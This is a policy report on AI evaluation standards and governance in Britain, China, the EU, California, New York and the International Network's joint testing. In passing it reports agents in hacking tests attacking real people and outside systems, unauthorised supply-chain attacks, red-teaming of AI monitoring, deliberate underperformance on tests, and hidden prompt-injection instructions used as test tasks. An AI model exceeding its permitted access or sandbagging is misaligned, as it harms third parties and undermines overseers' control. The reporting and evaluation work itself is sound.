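Most of the advice followed over the next two years. AISI published principles for testing safeguards in February 2025 and its protocol for elicitation experiments that July, and the Network's guide to automated benchmarks came out a year later. This order let the institute write about problems it had already met, but companies had to develop their own habits in the meantime and may be reluctant to change them.

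### Spreading a method through software

AISI has probably influenced other evaluators more through software than through documents. In May 2024 it released Inspect, a free toolkit for building tests, running them on different models and scoring the results. techUK's *Fourth Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024) noted that the institute saw open-source software as a way to coordinate the many groups involved.

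Two years later, AISI reported that more than 240 people had contributed code to Inspect and that a companion collection offered over 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months, then dropped its own framework, saying that some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build. Other governments' institutes also use Inspect, and METR has built its testing platform on it.

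Evaluators use AISI's software voluntarily, because writing their own is slow and dull. Those who use it also adopt AISI's way of structuring a test and recording what happened. The software automatically produces the detailed logs that the Network otherwise has to ask evaluators for.

Even with shared software, scores may not be comparable, because two teams running the same evaluation in Inspect can choose different settings, though these should be visible in the logs. A fault in a ready-made evaluation could also affect every organisation that uses it.

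In June 2026 AISI added the Engineering Playbook, a guide to everything else that large-scale testing requires. It has five parts:

- Evaluate: the framework for writing and running repeatable tests.
- Isolate: keeping a test contained, with stricter containment for riskier work.
- Connect: managing and auditing researchers' calls to the companies whose models they test.
- Run: the machines, data and computing that researchers work with.
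- Scale: hosting the largest open-weight models.

AISI offers these as a "reference architecture" for organisations that want to build their own version of the institute. These organisations can adopt one part without the others.

Isolating agents has been harder than one might expect from the Playbook. During one of AISI's hacking tests, agents acted against real people. They had internet access because the institute wanted them to have the tools of a real attacker. Before resuming its riskiest tests, AISI tightened that access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed the tests and their surroundings. The incident is awkward for an institute that others copy, but AISI's public account of what went wrong may be as useful to them as the Playbook.

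### Best practice without a mandate

On 12 October 2026 AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which extended its work from testing by evaluators to the practices of developers. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had earlier promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

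The paper mainly argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems. The gap is widest for risks that now appear earlier, during development. This is a serious problem for the usual sequence of testing a model and then deciding whether to release it, because an agent that attacks an outside system during testing has done harm before the company makes that decision.

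AISI therefore calls for new technical practices and controls, and wants to develop them with companies and experts from other governments. Its own research gives some idea of the problems it has in mind. In July it published early lessons from attacking the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own agents. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

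The paper states that AISI "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The institute hopes that agreed practices could later inform formal technical standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) had argued that such institutes suit this work because they combine technical expertise and international contacts with a government's power to bring people together.

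This order seems sensible for methods that are still changing, because a practice that several developers have tried is less likely to fail as a standard than one a committee has imagined. But the approach depends on developers being willing to take part, and AISI had just been reminded how little it can do when cooperation stops.

### The dispute over American models

AISI depends on developers agreeing to show it their models before release. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, and AISI did not get access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

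Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. It was the second refusal within a month for Anthropic, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

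A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. This claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's record of routine testing before release, unless American testers had usually finished first or nobody had enforced the policy.

Accounts also differ on how far the restriction went. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes a block on all testing bodies outside the United States. Politico's sources described a request to wait, and British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

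Whatever its extent, the restriction did not last long. On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed reports that the White House had reversed its decision. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This followed weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, some at a gathering hosted by King Charles in Scotland, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Narayan did not list all the models, but AISI had regained some access to OpenAI's by November, because the company says the institute tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*).

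Narayan acknowledged the weakness of Britain's position. The minister told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

### Would a legal right to test have helped?

Some in Britain want to replace voluntary cooperation with law. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers for model access. Others concern independent verification of safety claims, controls on training and internal use, safety evidence before release, and a power to stop. The committee covers much of the same ground as AISI's October paper, but it wants Parliament to act rather than relying on voluntary practice, as AISI does.

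The case for a right of access is that early testing gets problems fixed. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. An institute that tests only after release can still find weaknesses, but by then attackers can look for them too.

A British law would help most when a company is reluctant to hand over a model, because the company might lose the British market if it refused. The law would have helped much less in September, when the US government was the reluctant party. In June, the US government had already used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. If the US ordered a company to withhold a model and Britain ordered it to hand the model over, the company would most likely obey the US and keep the model out of Britain.

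A law compelling developers to cooperate could also make them less cooperative. They now give AISI versions of their models without safeguards and let it attack their internal monitoring, but a company that resented the law might hand over only what it specified. That risk is a reason to write the law carefully, and perhaps to keep it in reserve, but it doesn't make the present arrangement any more secure.

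Even without cooperation, AISI could still download and test open-weight models. In July it found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Britain would then learn about new dangers roughly half a year late, which is a long delay because the institute's hardest test remains useful for less time than that.

The government has so far promised narrower changes. Infosecurity Magazine reports that its planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill concern serious AI incidents and near misses, including how organisations identify and report them. The magazine does not mention a right to test models.

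### What China requires before release

China requires public-facing generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment before release. Their providers must also register with regulators. Both requirements come from Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in 2023.

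But the assessment mostly covers matters other than catastrophic risk. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commerce, respects people's rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. A model could meet all these requirements and still be able to help someone grow a pathogen. The Measures concern services for the public, so they do little about models that developers use only internally.

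The details are in GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. It covers 31 kinds of risk and specifies how to test for them. The "T" marks it as recommended, not compulsory, but providers that must pass the assessment have an obvious reason to follow it.

TC260's 2024 document on the same subject shows that Chinese requirements can be specific. Providers had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse. No American or British guideline on catastrophic risk has a pass mark like this. But a 95% refusal rate would be far too lenient for questions about weapons, because an attacker can keep asking until the model answers.

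### China's guidance on catastrophic risk

Chinese documents that do deal with catastrophe are voluntary.

| Document | Who produced it | Binding? | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes | Not a main target |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | TC260 | No, but it details how to meet the Measures' goals | Not a main target |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | TC260 and the national computer emergency response team | No | Weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, in general terms |
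| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025) | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | No | Thresholds for hacking, biology and loss of control |
| AI Safety Commitments (2024, updated 2025) | AI companies, through a state-backed industry alliance | No | Possibly, under "abuse" in "frontier fields" |

TC260's framework matters mainly as a sign of what officials take seriously. The September 2025 version added preventing loss of control as a governance principle. It also proposes grading risks by where and at what scale people use a system, and by how intelligent it is. The committee meant the framework to inform later rules, and an evaluator would need much more detail to build a test from it.

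The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, looks much more like an American company's safety policy. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for more protection and oversight, while its "red lines" can lead to restrictions on further development or release. It recommends predicting a model's abilities before training, testing the model before deployment and monitoring it afterwards.

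For biology, one of the framework's red lines is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful agents, and the tests it prescribes include the benchmarks WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. This is more specific than the three leading American frameworks. But both benchmarks consist of written questions, so they have the weakness that the Boston trial exposed.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is China's closest equivalent to other countries' safety institutes. It links existing research bodies and has no regulatory powers. In July 2025 it convened a meeting where Chinese companies updated their safety commitments. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, had signed the first version in December 2024, and five more joined for the update. The new text includes a request that signatories assess the abuse of AI "in frontier fields",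 a phrase that Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

The companies' results are harder to find than their promises. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but did not publish the evaluations. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, has been somewhat more open. It evaluated 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Zhipu and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could use the models to produce complete attack code, which is close to what an uplift study measures.

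Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require catastrophic-risk evaluations and make frontier developers maintain safety policies with thresholds. Their best argument is that China already has officials who review models before release and standards that contain numerical requirements, both of which Britain and the United States would have to create first. Still, testing whether a model helps with biological weapons requires different experts from testing its political content, as well as secure handling of dangerous questions. If the results stayed confidential, outsiders would also have little basis for trusting them.

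Support for such tests goes beyond academics. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists experts from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among its contributors. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the report. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and keeping the option to shut a system down. It does not represent the official position of any company or country.

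The same report assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Most do fairly well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical evaluation and verifying compliance. The assessment relies on public documents, so it probably misses some confidential testing. But the pattern is plausible, because governments can found an institute much faster than they can train people to run a good evaluation.

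### Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Canada and France

Unlike China, these five countries all belong to the Network. They work much less with unreleased frontier models than Britain does, and much of their guidance is for organisations that use AI.

Singapore has no general AI law, and its safety institute is based at Nanyang Technological University. The government's testing tools and its starter kit for applications built on language models address problems such as invented facts, leaked data and undesirable content. A bank or hospital needs to check for these problems before it offers a chatbot to customers.

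Singapore also brings together people who rarely write joint documents on catastrophic risk. The steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes an official from Singapore's technology regulator, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, and researchers from Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. They took part as individuals. The first edition, in 2025, set priorities for safety research, so its contribution to standards is indirect.

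Japan's AI safety institute is part of a government technology agency and cannot compel companies to do anything. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes the technology and has no penalties for developers. In 2024 the institute published separate guides to evaluation and red-teaming. The evaluation guide covers fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability, misinformation and high-risk uses, so catastrophic misuse is at most a small part of it.

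South Korea has gone furthest in law. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives the country's safety institute a statutory basis. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and report to the science ministry how they did so. This comes close to a duty to evaluate frontier models, but the act leaves most of the method to guidelines, and few models, if any, may meet the computing threshold at first.

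Canada's institute, founded in November 2024, advises and does research. A bill that would have regulated high-impact AI systems lapsed in January 2025. The institute's guidance on what evaluators should disclose applies to any kind of test, not only tests for catastrophic risk.

France created its institute in early 2025 by linking existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, and LNE, the national measurement laboratory. LNE already certifies companies' processes for developing AI, which gives France experience with conformity assessment that most safety institutes lack. The French institute has no regulatory powers, and the legal duties on frontier developers come from the European Union.

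The emphasis on everyday reliability has a practical reason. A country can test a released product for bias or invented facts without anyone's permission, and its own businesses can use the results. An institute that wants to test whether an unreleased model can help with weapons needs the developer's consent, a version without safeguards, and staff cleared to handle dangerous material. Even Britain, which has invested the most in this kind of testing, lost access to some models for a time.

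| Country | Legal power over developers | Access to models | Kind of standard produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | None for its institute | Before release, by voluntary agreement | Shared software, published methods and voluntary best practice, mainly for catastrophic risk |
| China | Regulators can require an assessment before release of many public services | Through registration and assessment of domestic services | Detailed recommended standards, mainly on content; voluntary frameworks on catastrophic risk |
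| Singapore | No general AI law | Released models, or by agreement | Testing tools and guides for everyday reliability |
| Japan | AI law without penalties | Released models, or by agreement | General guides to evaluation and red-teaming |
| South Korea | Risk-management duties for the largest models | Developers report to the ministry; the institute tests by agreement | Government guidelines on meeting the law |
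| Canada | None for its institute | Released models, or by agreement | Guidance on disclosure for all kinds of test |
| France | None for its institute; EU law applies | Released models, or by agreement | Advice on choosing evaluations; certification of AI development processes by LNE |

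## What evaluation standards does the law require?

Laws on technical subjects often state a duty in general terms and leave the detail to another document. For example, a law may require electrical appliances to be safe, while a technical standard specifies how much insulation a wire needs and how to test it. Engineers can then update the standard without waiting for a legislature. The arrangement also gives the people who write the standard a good deal of power over what the law requires in practice.

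The European Union and California both regulate frontier AI in this way, although there were hardly any existing standards for them to adopt. The EU had independent experts write a substitute, and California let the companies decide the details.

### The EU's duty and the code behind it

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, could spread widely, and could significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

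Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No settled protocols exist for catastrophic risk, so a company can't learn from the Act how to run its tests. European standards committees may eventually supply a harmonised standard. Until then, companies can rely on the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which turns the Act's safety and security duties into ten commitments and gives the detail in appendices.

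### What counts as a rigorous evaluation

Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter sets requirements for the tests in the full assessment that a company must complete before it puts a model on the market. The requirements don't apply to quicker checks during development. Every test in the full assessment needs three qualities.

| Quality | Meaning | Ways to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting | Large enough samples; repeated runs; keeping test data out of training; reading transcripts |
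| External validity | The result can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test | Recording how the test differs from the real world and how varied it is |
| Reproducibility | Others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | Independent repetition; giving the AI Office, the EU's supervisor, the data and code; using public tools or technical standards |

The Code offers these ways of showing each quality as examples and gives no figures for them. A developer that tests a model on 100 tasks, with a margin of error of eight points, could therefore argue that its sample is large enough, and the appendix contains no rule for deciding whether it is.

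The Code's rules on elicitation are more specific. Testers must be at least as skilled at elicitation as the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios, and must give the model tools and software that at least match those of the finished product. A company whose scenarios include a well-funded group would struggle to justify testing with a small token budget. But the company writes the scenarios, so it could reduce the effort required by imagining weaker attackers. Testers must also minimise the risk that a model underperforms on purpose, but evaluators have no accepted remedy for this problem.

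Testers need expertise in both evaluation and the danger concerned, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough computing power to repeat long runs. They also need enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. OpenAI, which signed the Code, gave Apollo three days with Astra. That doesn't prove a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and other testers may have had longer, but it shows that a tester can get far less time than the Code suggests.

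### When a company can skip outside evaluators

The Code requires independent outside evaluators as well as internal tests, with two exceptions. Both could become large loopholes.

A company does not need outside evaluators if the new model is as safe as an earlier one that has already passed the full process. To show this, the company must find that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one, within a negligible margin, on relevant lightweight benchmarks. A saturated benchmark would give both models the same score even if the new one were much more dangerous. The Code partly guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and ruling out the exception if the company knows of other differences that could materially raise the risk.

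A company can also go ahead without a qualified evaluator if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Because so few qualified evaluators are available, a company could often search in good faith and still fail to appoint one.

An evaluator counts as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A small firm that depended on one developer's fees would probably fail this test. The Code doesn't specify what share of a firm's income can come from one developer before the firm counts as dependent. The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

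### A moving standard

Many of the Code's requirements refer to the "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available. Tying requirements to the state of the art keeps the Code from going out of date when a test saturates or a new elicitation technique appears. But a company can't be certain beforehand that its tests will qualify, and the AI Office may have to judge them afterwards.

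The Code is also more demanding than NIST's draft guidelines about what happens after the test. For each of the four dangers it names, a company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company must add a safety margin and may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. But the company chooses the tiers and decides what risk is acceptable, and it can express its estimate of the risk in words such as "moderate". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the Code, but their published biology thresholds contain no test scores, which seems inconsistent with the requirement that tiers be measurable.

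By the time of release, the company must normally give the AI Office a report with all the relevant results, an account of how it elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company can't redact this report unless national security law requires it. This handles the problem of secret evidence well because a public body can read what would be dangerous to publish, though it could work less well for tests that American agencies have classified. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

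### Who signed, and what they gain

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta are not on the list. Meta said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. All three companies still have to comply with the Act if they offer their models in the EU.

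For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. A company that hasn't signed must show that its own measures are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

CSET describes the benefit of signing the Code as a "presumption of conformity", but this seems too strong. The Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could still find that a signatory had broken the law.

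### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to models, require companies to reduce risks, have a model restricted or withdrawn, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the office will try technical discussions first. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission can test a model itself and appoint independent experts to help.

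The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the requests on safety covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. They went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, the Commission also sent these companies guidelines on carrying out outside evaluations. If the AI Office judges their answers against those guidelines, it will have created a standard without going through a standards committee.

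ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act. Her description goes further than Article 55, which requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not say that an outsider must do either. The firm requirement for outside testing comes from the Code. This makes little difference to the Code's signatories, but Meta, which has not signed it, could argue that thorough internal tests are enough.

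The AI Office has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their agents got into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November it sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had happened and which took place in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

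These incidents raise a harder legal problem because, according to lawyers cited by Constantin, the Act's research exemption covers testing before release. If they are right, the AI Office can examine how a company tested a model that it later sold, but may be unable to penalise harm that the model did during the test. Signatories of the voluntary code have promised to manage risks throughout development, but the code can't extend the Act. The exemption would leave a large gap if, as AISI argues, serious risks now appear earlier in development.

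In early November Virkkunen said that the usual first step is a request for information, and that a formal investigation may follow. The EU AI Office may also lack the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

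### California lets companies write the standard

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, crimes by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control. Its most extensive requirements apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

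The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires these developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they approach using national, international and industry standards. A developer could comply by explaining which standards it considered and why it didn't adopt them. This is a weaker requirement than the duty to show alignment with standards described in Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*

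Where no standard exists, the developer can say so and describe its own method. The law doesn't specify which standards or methods a framework must contain, but a developer has to follow whatever it publishes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In effect, the state enforces a standard that each developer writes for itself.

This gives companies a reason to be vague, because a specific promise carries more legal risk. Suppose one developer promises to test every model on hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and another promises "appropriate elicitation". If both later run a hurried test with 1 million tokens, the first has clearly broken its promise, but the second can argue that its test was appropriate.

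The penalty is small in either case, at most $1 million per violation. The EU's 3% penalty would be $15 million for a company with $500 million in revenue and $600 million for one with $20 billion.

### The first year in California

Before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the state had no systematic way to check whether companies kept their promises. The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. It also quoted Governor Newsom, who had signed the law, as saying it "does a little, not enough".

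A year later, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defended SB 53's approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice. They see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence. Companies know most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write better rules, without having committed to poor ones too early.

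But Singer and colleagues say implementation is still at an early stage. California has yet to settle how detailed the frameworks should be, which companies the policies should cover, and how officials should sort incident reports. They also want the state to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Much of the "verify" half of the approach is therefore not yet in place, which supports the advocacy group's objection. The decision about detail matters most for testing, because it determines whether a vague framework is acceptable.

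The Carnegie writers have varied experience with the subject, and some now have a stake in it. Since working on the report, one has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' risk summaries and incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic. A member of the report's advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

### New York gives a regulator the pen

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but adds a regulator that can write rules. Governor Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 while complaining that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

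The amendments to New York's RAISE Act adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law also creates an office with the power to make rules within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

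That power could solve the problem of vague frameworks. If its authority extends that far, the office could require every large developer to report its token budgets, the number of attempts per task and the margin of error. It could also borrow from NIST's drafts, which would turn voluntary guidance into a legal requirement in one state and probably change what companies do everywhere. But a financial regulator will have to hire people who understand AI evaluation, whom other governments and the companies also want.

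### Who would write federal standards?

Three major proposals on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Unlike the voluntary White House Accord, they would create legal powers. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

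The proposals differ in how much of the standard-writing would pass to the government.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Companies would presumably keep writing their own, with the regulator's evaluations as a check.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The regulator would have to decide what evidence is good enough for approval, and companies would treat those decisions as the standard.
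- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could develop tests from what they saw there, although most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

NIST also belongs to the Commerce Department, so its guidelines would be an obvious starting point under any of the three.

### Could one report satisfy the EU and California?

Companies would save a lot of work if they could write a single document for both laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus is emerging around published safety frameworks, and OpenAI has already written one framework with both laws in mind. The laws' main provisions on evaluation compare as follows.

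| Subject | EU Code | SB 53 | Would the EU text do for California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Four named risks, including manipulation, and any others the company identifies | Three kinds of incident, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Mostly, if the company also applies California's definition |
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers and a safety margin | The company's own thresholds | Yes |
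| Test methods | Appendix 3 | The methods in the company's framework | Yes, if the framework describes them |
| Existing standards | Companies may be able to rely on international standards | The framework must explain the company's approach to them | Only with an added explanation |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | The company describes how it uses them | Yes |
| The company's internal use of a model | Part of the risk assessment | In the framework, with summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services | In substance, but the company must send the summaries separately |
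| The framework | Unredacted to the AI Office; a public summary if necessary | Published, with redactions for trade secrets and security | No, if the company publishes only a summary |
| Results | Full report to the AI Office, sometimes up to 15 business days late | Public summary by release | No, it needs a public version on time |

A company could use the same tests to comply with both laws, but it would need separate documents, because the AI Office has to see details that would be dangerous to publish and California requires publication. The company could write the European report first, then extract the Californian documents from it and add the explanation of standards. Starting from California's requirements wouldn't work, because a company can meet them without outside evaluators or Appendix 3's level of rigour.

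California's law may reach further than the EU's in one respect. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that a developer's framework must assess catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. If the EU's research exemption covers unreleased models, California could receive information about them that the AI Office has no power to demand.

A company may also prefer to keep the two texts different. Describing its methods in detail helps it show that it complies in Europe, but if it puts the same detail in its Californian framework, the state can enforce every sentence as a promise. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to leave the detail out.

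## How do the national institutes agree on methods?

The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science test models together and try to agree on how evaluators should work. The network has no legal powers, although one of its members, the EU's AI Office, enforces the AI Act.

The Network began with the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which ten countries and the EU endorsed in May 2024. By the Network's first meeting, in San Francisco that November, Kenya had joined, and Germany and Italy took part only through the EU (Adan, Guest and Araujo, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The members have not changed since and are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

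The United States was the first chair of the International Network. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, members agreed to work on safety research, testing methods, common ways of interpreting tests, and helping more countries take part. At the launch, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million, the main research funding, for the risks of AI-generated content such as fake images, so catastrophic risk was only part of the agenda from the start.

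Adan and colleagues considered the Network a gathering of institutes rather than an organisation, because it had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They proposed voting members, associates, observers and a small secretariat. The Network now has a coordinator, but its published documents describe no voting rules.

### Why "safety" left the name

The Network took its current name in December 2025 at a meeting in San Diego, where Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, talked mostly about public trust, which the government considers vital to getting people to use AI.

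NIST gave the American explanation two months later in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It said that CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests.

Britain and the United States can cooperate on measurement despite these different aims, because neither has to persuade the other how dangerous AI is. But they no longer share a stated purpose on catastrophic risk.

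### One model, three sets of scores

Before the first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published their scores.

| Test | Singapore | Britain | United States | Why the scores differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), % correct | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | How software picked out the model's answer, and how long the model could write |
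| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension), score out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | Different prompts |

The institutes chose different prompts for the reading test to see how much the prompt mattered. The American institute spent more time on its prompt and told the model to reason step by step. But nobody had intended the gap in the mathematics scores. All three institutes had given the model eight worked examples, and they found the cause of the gap only by exchanging code and reading one another's logs.

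A company that had promised extra safeguards at a score of 80 on the reading test would have had to add them based on the American result, but not based on the other two. The original 6.5-point gap in mathematics was also large enough to matter, and readers could not have told from the published scores alone that it came from the testers' software.

A second exercise, in February 2025, looked at whether results change with the language of the test. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it.

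### Testing agents in nine languages

The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest yet and the first to cover AI agents. According to *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on hacking. The paper does not list the United States as a participant, although the hacking tests used CAISI's code for one benchmark. American representatives did attend that month's meeting of the Network's directors, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

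The institutes tested two unnamed models for fraud and leaks, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, some had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, and others were innocent requests that were easy to carry out unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. The larger model behaved acceptably in about 46% of cases and the smaller one in about 23%.

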